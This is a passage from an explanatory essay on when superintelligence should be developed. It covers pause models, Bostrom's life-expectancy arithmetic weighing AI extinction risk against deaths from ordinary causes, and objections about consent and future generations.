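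This result applies to state risks. If the danger comes from making a discovery rather than from living with it, speed matters only if making two discoveries at once is more or less dangerous than making them one after the other. For AI, making them at once could easily be more dangerous, because companies racing to build AI have less time to test each system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up all technology together, and note that favouring vaccines over pathogen engineering may do more good than changing the overall speed. A pause on superintelligence would slow only one technology.

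A badly designed pause could also make AI more dangerous, so that w rises over time. McAleese worries that cheaper computers would let many more groups build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff. Bostrom adds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that research might move into secret or military programmes, and that a temporary ban might become permanent.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single AI lab's choice of whether to pause for safety research. A month of research lowers every later hazard by some fraction but adds a month of exposure. If the later hazards total 0.1 and the research would cut them by 2%, they would fall by 0.002, so the pause reduces the total hazard if the extra month adds less than that. The basic version of the model assumes that the lab then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. This assumption fails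 when computing power is growing, because the lab has more of it when it resumes.

### Counting the deaths of people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. λ0 does not include these deaths because it covers only extinction. Bostrom asks what the best date would be for superintelligence to arrive if we counted only the interests of people who already exist. *Superintelligence* earlier made the same point briefly, and the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27* lists it as a reason for speed.

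Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today can expect about forty more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then lengthen the average life, compared with never launching it, if the risk w of killing everyone satisfied

(1 − w) × 1,400 > 40,

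which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Average life expectancy is a poor guide to what is acceptable. Bostrom notes that w could also stand for the expected share of people who die. By the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be acceptable if it let the rest live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models allow for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. With the middle value for this effect and no discounting, the limit falls only to about 93%.

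The timing model has the same form as the model with a remaining hazard, but it uses individual death rates instead of extinction hazards. Bostrom sets the death rate at 1/40 a year before the transition and 1/1,400 afterwards. With AI risk falling at 10% a year, the best policy is to launch once the risk is below 19%, compared with 0.7% when only extinction counts. At an initial risk of 10%, a five-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it made AI completely safe, because in the model 12% of people would die during the delay.

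That last figure is much too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 4% of the world's population dies in five years. Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, a five-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the AI risk from 10% to a little under 7%, and the risk threshold for launching would be about 7% instead of 19%. The qualitative conclusion still holds, since 7% is around ten times the risk that would be acceptable if only extinction counted.

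In many of Bostrom's models, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, because safety research may progress fastest once researchers can test the system directly. The pause should also depend on what the tests find. If medicine were about to cut death rates without superintelligence, a much longer wait would make sense. If death rates were going to fall by 90% in five years' time, for example, waiting fifty years would do people about as much harm as waiting ten years does now.

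People who agreed on every probability would still disagree on the date, because an 80-year-old might not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old has little to lose by waiting. Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's calculation ignores what people want, and that few would accept a substantial risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but Haggstrom fears that people in power will use it as though it did.

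The larger objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom deliberately sets them aside, and cites an earlier paper in which he found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. Extinction would prevent all later lives, but new generations would replace the people who died of ordinary causes during a delay.

Even modest concern for future people greatly reduces how fast AI risk must fall to justify waiting. If AI carries a 10% risk and only people now alive count, the risk must fall by about 0.7 percentage points a year. If the lives of future people together matter ten times as much as the long lives that people now alive could gain, the required fall is about 0.12 points a year, much closer to the 0.063 points for extinction alone.
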